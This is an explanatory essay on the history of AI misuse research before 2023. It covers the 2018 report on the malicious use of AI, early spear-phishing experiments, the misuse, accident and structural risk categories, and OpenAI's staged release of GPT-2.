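# AI misuse research before 2023 and the question of what changed that year

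## The claim that AI governance turned to misuse in 2023

AI governance is the laws, standards, company policies and international agreements that shape how people build and use AI. One danger it addresses is misuse, the deliberate use of AI by a person, group or state to harm others, such as cloning the voice of a victim's relative to commit fraud or having a chatbot write malware. Researchers were already studying misuse before chatbots were this capable, and a report on the malicious use of AI came out in 2018. But proposals to govern AI through international institutions multiplied in 2023.

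The main trigger was OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) credits the launch with "an unprecedented wave of policy responses". *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review by the law and AI institute LawAI, covers forty-nine proposals for new international AI bodies, some dating back to 2018. Many of the newer ones gave misuse as a reason to act. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), for example, cites a 2022 article on the dual use of drug-discovery AI and a 2023 piece on creating malware by chatting with a model.

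One reading of this history is that, until 2023, those who wanted to govern AI internationally had artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. On this reading, they turned in 2023 to the more immediate concern of people doing harm with general-purpose models, which can each do many different tasks, like the large language model behind ChatGPT. This reading could be wrong, because misuse may have been a reason for governing AI well before 2023, or AGI may have remained the main reason afterwards.

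Nobody appears to have argued in print for exactly the claim that AI governance turned to misuse in 2023. The nearest scholarly statement is in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024), which describes regulation before ChatGPT as aimed mostly at deepfakes (realistic synthetic photos, video or audio) or at the control of information. Its examples are the EU's 2022 amendments to the Digital Services Act and China's 2019 rules on online audio and video. ChatGPT then led policymakers to focus on general-purpose AI. This changed the kind of AI that regulators worried about but hardly changed the threat, since a deepfake made to swing an election is already misuse. An opinion column, *AI Debate* (2025), describes a move from keeping AGI in line with human values to stopping people from turning AI into a weapon, but it places that move in British policy in February 2025, two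 years too late to support the claim.

Some remarks in the literature cast doubt on the idea that AGI came first. In September 2023, Llerena described *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* as "among the first" articles to propose objectives for a global regime focused on AGI and other high-risk AI. If so, there were few AGI-centred proposals of that kind to turn away from. This is weak evidence, because authors have an incentive to stress their own novelty. LawAI's review of institutions refers to "renewed calls" for international bodies in 2023 and describes a plan that France and Canada launched in 2018 for an intergovernmental panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The review sorts its forty-nine proposals by function, such as building scientific consensus or enforcing restrictions, so it does not show how many were based on misuse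 and how many on AGI.

### AGI, general-purpose models and dual use

Such a count would be hard to make in any case, because the reading's two central terms overlap. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, which collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, places AGI among the contested terms for future systems. It recommends "general-purpose AI system" or "foundation model" (a broad model that developers can adapt to many applications) as more useful terms for regulators in many contexts, partly because versions of these systems already exist. But it also notes that neither term limits how capable a system can be. A proposal about "highly capable" general-purpose models may therefore concern the chatbots of its own year, their successors, or systems that amount to AGI.

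General-purpose models are also dual-use. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes such technologies in the World Health Organization's words: they are "intended for benefit, but might easily be misapplied to do harm". A model that helps a chemist plan a synthesis can also help a poisoner. The same would be true of AGI, so a proposal that centres on AGI can consistently include misuse among its reasons.

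### The opposite complaint

Many critics in 2023 believed that attention was instead moving away from present harms. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by leading AI scientists and company heads, that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The same month, the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* objected that a focus on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to the people and the planet that AI already affects, and pointed to the water and energy that large models consume. In June, the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* reported that many researchers and ethicists were frustrated by "doomsday talk dominating debates about AI". It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race to develop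 it, which suits technology firms, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

The complaint peaked around the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two days before it began, more than 100 civil society organisations wrote to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, calling the event a missed opportunity. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) presents the letter, which the campaign group coordinated with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. According to UNI Global Union, an international union federation that joined the letter, the signatories objected to "speculation about the remote 'existential risks' of 'frontier' AI systems". Frontier AI was that year's term for the most capable general-purpose models.

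Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that people could take extinction seriously and still talk about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, later ran experiments to test the "distraction hypothesis" that concern about existential risk crowds out concern about immediate harms. In three online surveys with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, they showed each participant five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or no news items in the control group. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how serious each would be.

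The existential items raised people's estimates of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in two of the studies. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which respondents rated as more likely than catastrophe throughout. One result suggested distraction, because people in the second study who had read the existential items rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The effect fell just short of significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the larger third study. This is good evidence about how readers respond to headlines, but the letter to Sunak was about who was included in the discussions and what ministers spent their time on, which a survey of the public cannot settle.

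The reading and the complaint can both be partly true. The reading concerns what policy papers recommended to governments and why, while the complaint concerns public debate, where extinction had become a prominent subject by the middle of 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article that disputes Nature's editorial, notes that existential risk had come up in the White House and 10 Downing Street before the summit.

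Both tendencies were visible at the Bletchley Park summit. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists misuse, chiefly by non-state actors, first among the summit's four categories of risk, followed by unexpected capabilities, "rogue AI" and the effects of AI's spread through society. It also reports that civil society groups were angry, and that US Vice President Kamala Harris asked of an elderly man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, "is that not existential for him?"

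Part of the disagreement is over how to classify the misuse of future models. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) cites testimony by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that systems able to enable biological weapons were likely within two to three years. If governance did turn to misuse in 2023, this concern is evidence of a turn towards the near term. A critic of the summit could instead see it as another forecast that drew attention away from harms that had already happened. The critics also differed on which harms counted as immediate. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts a House of Lords warning that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The near-term security risks the Lords listed were cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation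 material, terrorist content and disinformation, nearly all of which are forms of misuse. Faulty algorithms like the one in Harris's example belong to a different category.

### Misuse, accidents and structure

The standard distinction between misuse and accidents comes from the essay *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). In the essay, misuse covers people using AI unethically, most clearly when they act from malice, such as by using deepfakes for political disruption. Accidents are harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes.

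Structural risk, the category they wanted to add, arises from the way AI changes incentives and competition, and it can occur without malicious intent or a malfunction. Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to find hidden missiles and submarines by analysing surveillance data, a state that feared for its arsenal would have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive, and war could follow.

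Each category calls for a different remedy. A government can address misuse by trying to change a malicious person's motives or deny that person access to the technology, and it can address accidents by seeking more careful engineers and more reliable systems. Structural risk would remain much the same if any one person behaved better, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe looked to collective norms and institutions, including international ones. This complicates the reading somewhat, because their essay's case for international bodies rests mainly on competition between states and does not depend on AGI or misuse.

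Their essay from February 2019 also shows that misuse was an ordinary part of the vocabulary of AI risk almost four years before ChatGPT. They called the division into misuse and accidents "a prevailing approach in the field" and complained that analysts relied on it too heavily. Whether the people who drafted plans for international institutions used that vocabulary is a separate question.

The categories overlap. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in early 2018, commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.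 The accident therefore had structural causes. Negligence is also hard to classify. In the online discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter placed negligent disasters, which involve no intent to harm, somewhere between accident and misuse. Another replied that calling something an accident doesn't rule out blame, as with Boeing's 737 MAX.

### Why "near-term" and "misuse" are different distinctions

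This reading conflates two distinctions, one between present and distant dangers and the other between intended and unintended harm. The confusion is understandable, because the best-known long-term worry about AGI is an accident, the loss of control over a system whose goals differ from its makers', while the best-known misuses are things like phishing, which criminals already do. But there are also long-term misuse risks and present-day accident risks.

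Misuse can be a distant risk, and accidents can be a present one. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that if an AGI does what its designers want, they could use it to subjugate everyone else. This danger depends on AGI and grows as engineers get better at making the system obey. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) warned policymakers about machine learning failures in cars, financial markets, power plants, hospitals and weapons, none of which involve superintelligence.

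Dangers also move from long-term to near-term as the technology improves. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgments of 272 experts, described the use of AI to automate the discovery of software vulnerabilities, write sophisticated phishing campaigns and power disruptive malware as "already underway". A paper that warned of such attacks in 2018 was making a forecast. Whether a proposal counts as near-term therefore depends on the threat it names, its date and its author's expectations about progress.

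### Four questions to ask of a proposal

Answering four questions about a proposal is more informative than labelling it "AGI" or "misuse". Which threat does it name: misuse, accident, structural risk or some mixture? Which kind of AI would it govern: AGI, general-purpose models or narrower tools? Which instruments does it propose, for example a scientific panel, a licence or a limit on computing power? Does it call for states to act individually or together?

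*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, from November 2023, shows how the answers can diverge. Its instrument is an international limit on compute, the processing power needed to train advanced AI. The kind of AI at issue is AGI or beyond, and the recitals state that human-level AI and superintelligence should be developed only once the international community is confident of controlling them. On the threat, the recitals state that global security risks can come "either from uncontrolled artificial intelligence systems or from human misuse". The treaty centres on AGI but includes misuse among its reasons, so neither half of the reading describes it well.

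The treaty's pairing of misuse with uncontrolled AI is not new, as it closely resembles the division already prevalent in 2019. Its international scope is not new either, since France and Canada had looked to an international body in 2018. The treaty differs from their plan in using a compute cap, which would limit what anyone could build. Their panel, modeled on the IPCC, would have assessed the state of AI and left states free to act on its findings or ignore them.

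## The 2018 report on the malicious use of AI

In February 2018, twenty-six researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a hundred-page report on how people might use AI to do deliberate harm. The report considered only technology that already existed, at least as an early demonstration, or that might plausibly exist within five years. That period ended in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The report therefore counts against the idea that work on AI governance began to address near-term misuse only in 2023. It counts less against a narrower version of that idea, about international institutions, because it offers very little at that level.

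### Warnings before 2018

Computer scientists had raised the subject nine years earlier. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel of leading researchers to consider how AI would affect society, and it met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, by the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), summarises the discussions. One subgroup considered popular fears about the long run, and the panel was sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and of any large-scale loss of control. Another subgroup, on shorter-term challenges, discussed whether people, organisations and hostile governments might use AI for "malevolent purposes". Horvitz and Selman knew of no such case, but they found it easy to imagine malware that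 would study a person or an organisation over a long period and then secretly act against them. The panel wanted research on the threat to start before there was evidence of such crimes.

According to The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), the researchers paid particular attention to the danger that criminals would exploit AI systems, such as a speech synthesis system that could pass for a human being, as soon as anyone developed them. The newspaper may have overstated how much of the meeting dealt with misuse, since Horvitz and Selman's summary gives criminal and hostile use only a few sentences, in a paragraph that also covers privacy and cooperation between people and machines. Both accounts agree, however, that the panel considered misuse a shorter-term challenge and superintelligence a distant and doubtful prospect. The panel wanted a "re-focusing of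 attention on actionable, shorter-term challenges", which is close to what critics of the Bletchley Park summit asked for in 2023.

By 2016, two data scientists at the security company ZeroFOX had built a working demonstration of one kind of misuse, automated spear phishing. Phishing messages pose as something trustworthy to trick people into giving up information or money, and spear phishing tailors the message to one target. *Weaponizing data science for social engineering* (Seymour and Tully, 2016) described a program that picked out Twitter users and sent each of them a machine-written post containing a link. The researchers counted a click as a stand-in for a successful attack.

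In a pilot, Seymour and Tully sent 90 posts. The click rate was 17 per cent after two hours and between 30 and 66 per cent after two days. The range is wide because they could trace only 27 clicks to Twitter, and bots may have made some of the others. Even 30 per cent is well above the 5 to 14 per cent that earlier studies had found for mass phishing, and the range includes the 45 per cent that another study had found for large-scale phishing by hand.

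Seymour and Tully also ran a two-hour contest between the program and a person. The person reached about 200 targets and got 49 clicks, a rate of roughly 25 per cent, while the program reached 819 and got 275, or roughly 34 per cent. But the person copied and pasted messages to different hashtags, which is not how a skilled spear phisher works. The contest is good evidence that a program can outdo hasty manual spam, but it provides little evidence about whether a program could match a careful human attacker. Seymour and Tully expected criminals to have the same capability soon.

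Allen and Chan's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked at how governments had handled earlier dual-use technologies and what AI policy could learn from that experience. Early that year, Horvitz helped gather about 40 scientists, cybersecurity experts and policy specialists at Arizona State University for a workshop on "adverse AI outcomes". TechCentral describes it as a kind of doomsday game in which a red team attacked and a blue team defended. Elon Musk and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn funded the workshop.

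Brundage and colleagues cited much of this work, along with a congressional hearing, a White House workshop and a Department of Homeland Security report that had touched on malicious use. They thought a comprehensive analysis of AI and malicious intent was still missing, and that writers on AI and society had paid more attention to unintentional harms such as algorithmic bias. The earlier pieces do mostly deal with one kind of attack or one country's security, which supports the first point, even though authors tend to stress how new their own work is.

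### How the report came about

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* began with a workshop in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired it. On the first day, experts gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, and the participants split into groups to work out attack scenarios and then defences. A smaller group stayed for the second day and voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and tractable. Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft and sent it to the participants and other experts. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's page for the report, its authors came from 14 institutions, including OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and the Center for a New American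 Security (a defence think tank).

Some of the people most concerned with existential risk were already studying misuse by 2018, which one would not expect if governance thinking had moved from AGI to misuse in 2023. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk helped to organise the study, which covered phishing, drones and fake videos. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, which had also developed a set of principles for AI at a 2017 conference, helped to pay for it. The participants included several researchers who worked on keeping advanced AI under control. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was a co-author, and the 2023 compute-cap treaty cites his later testimony about biological weapons.

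Brundage and colleagues defined malicious use loosely, as all practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society". They distinguished it from unintended harm, which they took to be the subject of AI safety research. They also left out mass unemployment and other indirect effects, as well as what they called system-level threats, in which competitors skimp on safety while racing one another, or conflicts spiral out of control because autonomous weapons act so fast. Zwetsloot and Dafoe named these threats structural risks in a 2019 essay, which filled a gap that the report, also co-written by Dafoe, had deliberately left.

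Human-level AI is also mostly outside the report's scope. Brundage and colleagues mention a survey in which nearly all the AI researchers expected AI eventually to reach human level at every task in the survey, and most thought this more likely than not within fifty years. They set the consequences aside as hard to conceptualise, except in one paragraph of the conclusion that considers misuse of systems close to AGI. They suggest that highly capable systems might one day have a "just add your own goals" property, so that anyone who could hack or build one could direct it at a dangerous end. The damage could then be unprecedented in kind and scale.

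The University of Cambridge's public announcement looked further ahead than the report's own five-year horizon, referring to rapid growth in cybercrime and in the misuse of drones "during the next decade". The report has a chapter on the period beyond five years, but it concerns the balance between attackers and defenders and covers only the time before AI needs no human input.

### From the properties of AI to new threats

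Brundage and colleagues started from the premise that AI is dual-use. A drone that delivers parcels, for example, isn't very different from one that delivers explosives. They concluded that researchers may be unable to avoid producing work that someone could use to cause harm, and then inferred from five other properties of AI how the threats would change.

| Property of AI systems | Expected effect | Example |
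|---|---|---|
| They do some tasks faster or more cheaply than people, and more computers or copies mean more output | Familiar attacks become more frequent and reach more targets | Tailored phishing messages sent en masse |
| Software and research findings spread quickly | More people can carry out an attack | Other researchers reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks |
| They put distance between attacker and victim | More people are willing to attack, and investigators find it harder to trace them | An assassin uses an autonomous weapon instead of a handgun |
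| They can exceed human abilities | New kinds of attack become possible | Imitating a particular person's voice, or steering every drone in a swarm |
| They have weaknesses that people lack | Attackers can exploit the AI that others rely on | A few altered pixels make a self-driving car misread a stop sign |

The effect of cheap copies on the number of attacks is close to simple economics, but the claim that distance makes attackers less reluctant is more speculative. Brundage and colleagues support it by observing that military drone operators, who still have to watch their targets and pull the trigger, often develop post-traumatic stress. They infer that attackers who had to do neither would feel less reluctance. This is plausible, but stress after an attack is not the same as reluctance before it.

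Spear phishing is the clearest example of the economic argument. An attacker has to find a valuable target, research that person's friends and colleagues, and write a message that one of them might have written. Generic phishing takes none of this work, so criminals can profit by sending it to vast numbers of people, even though hardly anyone falls for it. Attackers therefore have to choose between sending generic messages to many people and tailored ones to a few.

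Automation changes that choice by making each message cheaper. Suppose an attacker gains *v* from each victim, succeeds with probability *p* and spends *c* on each message. A message is worth sending if *p* × *v* is greater than *c*. Seymour and Tully quote a success rate of 45 per cent for phishing by hand. At that rate, a handwritten message that costs 20 dollars in labour pays only against victims who will yield more than about 44 dollars. If a program can write one for two cents and it works 30 per cent of the time, the threshold falls to about seven cents. The costs are invented for illustration, but they show that a program doesn't need to write as well as a person if it is much cheaper. Attackers can then profit from victims who would yield too little to justify a handwritten message.

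Brundage and colleagues concluded from this that attackers might no longer need to speak their victims' language. Attackers might also become less selective, since they would have little reason to leave anyone out. At the same time, each attack could be more finely targeted, because software can also sort potential victims by wealth or political allegiance. The researchers thought the same reasoning applied to most cyberattacks, and to any physical or political attack that needs a lot of human labour.

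The argument concerns which attacks people have the resources to carry out, but defenders can use automation too, as spam filters already did in 2018. A large email provider can use data from all its users to improve one filter that protects them all from simple attacks. Brundage and colleagues said at the outset that they would not settle whether attackers or defenders would win in the long run, and their forecasts apply only if adequate defences are not developed.

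### Digital, physical and political attacks

The report sorts threats into three domains. In 2018 the theoretical case was strongest for the digital domain, but there was little evidence of actual crime. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, though they noted that investigators may struggle to tell AI from human labour or simple automation. The known examples were experiments by security researchers such as Seymour and Tully. In a survey at the Black Hat security conference, 62 per cent of respondents expected attackers to use AI within twelve months. Other evidence suggested slower progress. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest for programs that attack other systems while defending themselves, and the winner did poorly against human experts.

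The report illustrates the danger with short pieces of fiction. In one, criminals use neural networks to find flaws in software and build ransomware called WannaLaugh. Large companies are mostly safe because they have patched their systems, but older phones, laptops and household devices are not. Tens of millions of people have to pay 300 euros each to get their data back. The later analysis repeats the story's point that organisations with the most to lose will defend themselves first, which leaves individuals, small firms and poorer states exposed.

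The main worry in the physical domain was consumer robots. The Islamic State and Hamas had already used drones flown by human pilots. AI would add autonomy, so one person could launch many weapons at once and attack from further away. Brundage and colleagues expected defence to fall further behind attack, because radar, nets and lasers are expensive and an attacker can strike anywhere. They thought hardware would be easier to control than software. One company, DJI, had about 70 per cent of the consumer drone market, so a regulator could in principle set security standards for most consumer drones by dealing with DJI alone.

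In the political domain, unlike the others, the attacker is often a government, so remedies that rely on governments to restrain misuse do little to protect the victims. Brundage and colleagues thought that many authoritarian states could already gather data on most of their citizens but could not afford to make full use of it. AI would remove that limit by picking out the relevant video clips or the likely leaders of a dissident group. In one of their stories, a man posts angry messages about corruption, buys smoke bombs for a protest and is arrested the next day because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him.

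Democracies faced a different problem, declining trust in evidence. Forged video could show a politician saying appalling things, and the existence of such forgeries would also make it easier for a guilty person to dismiss a real recording as fake. In late 2017, while the report was still being written, people began posting pornographic deepfakes, and Reddit and other websites tried to suppress them. Brundage and colleagues thought the crackdown had probably slowed the technique's spread at least a little, and took it as a sign of how much depends on the platforms.

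The report barely mentions chemical and biological weapons. They come up as precedents, both in a list of dual-use technologies whose regulation might hold lessons for AI and in a comparison with the debate over "gain-of-function" research, in which biologists make organisms more dangerous to understand them. The closing analysis also mentions an attack on a facility for weapons of mass destruction, as the kind of massive harm that is least likely because the owners will protect themselves. None of the scenarios involves AI helping anyone design or make a poison or a pathogen. In this respect, the misuse that worried people in 2018 differed from the misuse that Amodei described to legislators a few years later.

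### Remedies

The report's four main recommendations are mild. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, and researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously. The field should borrow good practice from areas with more experience of dual-use problems, above all computer security, and should bring more kinds of people into the discussion. The clearest example of such a practice is red teaming, in which an organisation has experts attack its own systems to find weaknesses before attackers do.

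More inventive ideas are in Appendix B, a list of questions for further research. Brundage and colleagues presented them as possibilities to investigate rather than specific proposals that might prove unworkable. But several are detailed enough to show what an institution would have to do.

In a pre-publication risk assessment, researchers would ask what might happen if a new capability became widely available, then decide how much to publish. A laboratory can describe its result vaguely, publish an outline of the algorithm, or release the source code with a trained model and a tutorial. The more it publishes, the less skill an imitator needs. Computer security researchers already limited what they released, often by publishing a proof of concept instead of a working exploit. Brundage and colleagues suggested that software that imitates a given speaker's voice might be too risky to publish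 in full. They imagined coordinating institutions that would delay a paper until safeguards were ready while protecting the researchers' claim to priority. They also asked whether anyone can tell in advance which capabilities are especially open to abuse. OpenAI had to make that judgment a year later, when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages.

Central access licensing is an early version of what later writers called structured access. Customers use an AI system over the internet while the provider keeps the underlying code. The provider can forbid malicious use in its terms, which gives it legal recourse, and can limit how fast anyone uses the service, which makes mass phishing less economical. Companies were already selling image recognition this way for commercial reasons. Brundage and colleagues saw two weaknesses. An attacker might reconstruct the system by sending it many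 inputs and studying its answers, and the arrangement concentrates power in a few providers. Some people at the workshop considered concentration of power the biggest threat from AI, a view the report mentions but doesn't pursue because the topic was outside its scope.

Another idea was to share dangerous capabilities only within a vetted group, modelled on the centres through which companies tell one another about cyberattacks. To join, an organisation might have to show good security and safety routines, or agree to random inspections by other members or by an outside agency that they all accepted. The members could study a hazardous capability together and publish it if they found no harm in doing so. As in open research, more people would look for problems, but without making the capability available to everyone. The arrangement also requires rival laboratories to trust one another, and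 the appendix leaves open how they would build that trust.

The most far-reaching proposals concern hardware. AI was increasingly running on specialised chips, and Brundage and colleagues thought it might be easier to add security features to these than to computers in general. A chip could be designed to release a copy of a trained model only after the original was deleted, which would keep the number of copies fixed. This would be useful if a system was harmful in the wrong hands. Chips could also restrict who used them or keep records for an auditor. But secure processors cost much more than ordinary ones, nobody was known to have developed them for AI, and a manufacturer could secretly undermine the security of its own product.

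Finally, governments or others could monitor computing hardware. Brundage and colleagues compared this with the monitoring of fissile material and chemical plants under the nuclear and chemical weapons agreements. They suggested a public or semi-public database of where the world's computing power is, which would help to show who could attack and defend. Stronger measures, such as enforceable limits on how people use hardware, would also need such a database. They wondered whether it would have to include video game consoles, which made up a large share of the world's computing power, and whether publishing the figures might set off a wasteful race to have the most computing power. The compute cap in the treaty of November 2023 is the kind of limit that such a database would make possible.

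The appendix takes its model for compute monitoring from arms control treaties but doesn't propose such a treaty for AI. Its legal section has only one question about international agreements, which is whether they could encourage collaboration on AI security. The rest of the section covers liability, government departments and whether machines should have to identify themselves as machines. Other passages in the report may explain why. Brundage and colleagues thought that a strong ban on autonomous weapons was unlikely in the near term because key states opposed it, and that arms control would in any case not stop determined non-state attackers. They also mention a United Nations group that had failed to make progress on norms for hacking, apparently because some states wanted to keep the freedom to hack.

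Brundage and colleagues preferred meetings of experts as precedents. At a NATO conference in Garmisch in 1968, specialists agreed that unreliable software was a growing danger and sketched practices that later became standard. At Asilomar in 1975, biologists promoted a moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA and started work on ways to contain the organisms. The AAAI panel chose Asilomar for its 2009 meeting partly because of this association, but Horvitz and Selman thought the situations differed, since progress in AI had been gradual and, to some people, disappointing. By 2018, Brundage and colleagues felt enough urgency to cite Asilomar without that reservation.

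The report deals with the misuse of AI that already existed or was close to existing, mostly tools for particular tasks. It proposes measures ranging from research norms to hardware monitoring. It directs them at researchers, companies and national governments, and only rarely at states acting together.

### Reactions to the report

Some early readers thought the report alarmist. The Guardian comment piece *Worry less about the march of the robots, more about techno panic* (2018) opens with the report's most lurid scenario, in which a cleaning robot slips into Germany's finance ministry, recognises the minister and detonates a bomb. It presents the report as the latest in a series of warnings about AI. A blog post, *What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?* (2018), mocks the report's length and the "august set of bodies" behind it.

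The charge of panic has some merit. The stories are memorable and come without probabilities, so a reader could easily conclude that killer cleaning robots were as likely as better phishing. But Brundage and colleagues did warn that the scenarios were not definitive forecasts and that some might be impossible within five years or might never happen. They also acknowledged many disagreements among themselves. Most of the analysis is fairly sober, predicting cheaper versions of crimes that were already common.

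Vice raised a different doubt, that AI in 2018 was not very good. Systems could beat people at Go but struggled with more mundane tasks, like telling a turtle from a gun. This is a reason to doubt that anyone would soon build a highly capable AI criminal, but it doesn't answer the other half of the report's case, which concerns attacks on AI systems. If a system can mistake a turtle for a gun, an attacker may be able to cause that mistake deliberately. Brundage and colleagues included the unreliability of AI among the five properties from which they derived new threats.

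The Vice article also described the workshop as a discussion of how "superhuman artificial intelligence" could be used maliciously. The report says that AI can exceed human performance at particular tasks, but it puts general human-level AI outside its main scope. Descriptions like this one could make a casual reader think that a study of near-term misuse was about superintelligence, and may have contributed a little to the later impression that nobody had looked at misuse before 2023.

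A more practical worry was that restrictions on publishing could slow research and protect incumbents. Brundage and colleagues anticipated this, writing that companies should not use concerns about misuse as an excuse for secrecy when their real motive is to stay ahead of competitors. They added that anyone who withholds research should give the reasons publicly so that others can judge them, and they urged policymakers to avoid measures that hold back research unless the benefits are commensurate. This answers the objection in principle, but outsiders can't easily check a company's reasons for secrecy when the evidence is itself secret.

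A further weakness, and one that is harder to answer, is that the report often leaves unclear how much of the harm is due to AI. Brundage and colleagues conceded that the threat from weaponised drones exists independently of AI, and that propaganda does not need AI to be effective. A policy aimed at AI might do little about either. The spear-phishing example does not have this problem, because the cost of human labour had been holding those attackers back.

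### The scenarios and later events

The report's forecasts are hard to score because they don't include probabilities and some describe things that were already happening on a small scale. A scenario can also come true in two stages, first when the technology exists and then when criminals use it widely.

Faked video came first. It was circulating before the report was published, and both China and the EU adopted rules bearing on it within five years of the report's release. Voice imitation technology was close behind. In the week the report was released, Import AI (2018), a newsletter by report co-author Jack Clark, discussed research at the Chinese company Baidu that could clone a voice from a few short samples. Clark expected such work to hasten the day when someone could record a person through a compromised device and then generate entirely new speech in that person's voice. The report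 had described most people's inability to mimic another person's voice as an obstacle, and that obstacle was already disappearing.

The forecast about chatbots was right about the technology and nearly exact in its timing. Brundage and colleagues had suggested that convincing chatbots might win a victim's trust through longer dialogues "as AI develops further". ChatGPT came out about three months before the five years were up and gave anyone with an internet connection access to a system capable of long, fluent conversation. By 2023 researchers were also writing about creating malware by chatting with a model, a use the report had not described.

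The AI-enabled hacking and phishing that the report forecast have also occurred. No such attack had been publicly documented in February 2018, but by 2026 *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* described them as already underway. This supports the direction of the report's digital forecasts. It doesn't show whether criminals were using AI on a large scale before early 2023, so the forecasts may have come true late. Nor does it confirm a scenario like WannaLaugh, which requires attackers to stay ahead of defenders for months as well as to have the tools.

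The prediction about drones is harder to test, because a simple count of attacks would not be enough. The Islamic State and Hamas were flying armed drones before the report came out, and more such attacks with human pilots would continue an existing trend. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to add autonomy, in the form of weapons that find their own way, recognise a target or fly in a swarm under one person's command. The relevant evidence would be how often attackers, especially small groups without an army's resources, have used drones that did these things. The scenario of the cleaning robot in the finance ministry also depends on service robots being so common in public buildings that nobody notices an extra one.

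## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT, OpenAI announced a general-purpose language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei helped write the announcement and had worked on the 2018 report on malicious use, which suggested that researchers assess the risks of a new capability before publishing it. GPT-2 gave them a chance to try this with a model of their own.

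### One model, many misuses

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in a text from the words before it. To write an article, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text and repeats. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the training text came from 8 million web pages, found through links on Reddit that users had rated well. The largest version had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions. Web pages include answered questions, summaries and translations, so learning to predict them gave GPT-2 some ability to answer questions, summarise and translate without being trained specifically to do so. Specialised systems still did better at many of these tasks.

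About half of GPT-2's samples on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable. The model could do much worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

OpenAI listed four kinds of misuse: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. Each takes a lot of writing, and GPT-2 could reduce the labor involved. Brundage and colleagues had made the same argument about spear phishing. A user could also fine-tune the model by training it a little further on a narrower set of texts. OpenAI did this with Amazon reviews, producing a version that wrote reviews to match a chosen star rating. Apart from that demonstration, the case for caution in February rested mostly on OpenAI's hand-picked samples and on what similar technology had already done with images, audio and video.

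### Four releases in nine months

In February 2019, OpenAI released only the smallest version of GPT-2. It withheld the training data, the training code and the larger models' weights, the parameter values needed to run them. It promised to discuss the decision again in six months but set no dates for further releases. In May, it announced a plan to release the models one after another. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's own account of the episode, counts February as the first stage of that plan. The Decoder's 2026 article *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* instead treats May as a change of position.

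| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Reasons OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Larger versions might help people produce deceptive or abusive text at scale, and a delay would give the field time to discuss the problem |
| May | 355 million | The risk was much lower than with the largest version, and many groups could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Partners' research, useful applications of the smaller models and minimal evidence of misuse |
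| November | 1.5 billion | Readers found its text only slightly more credible than the previous version's, and there was still no strong evidence of misuse |

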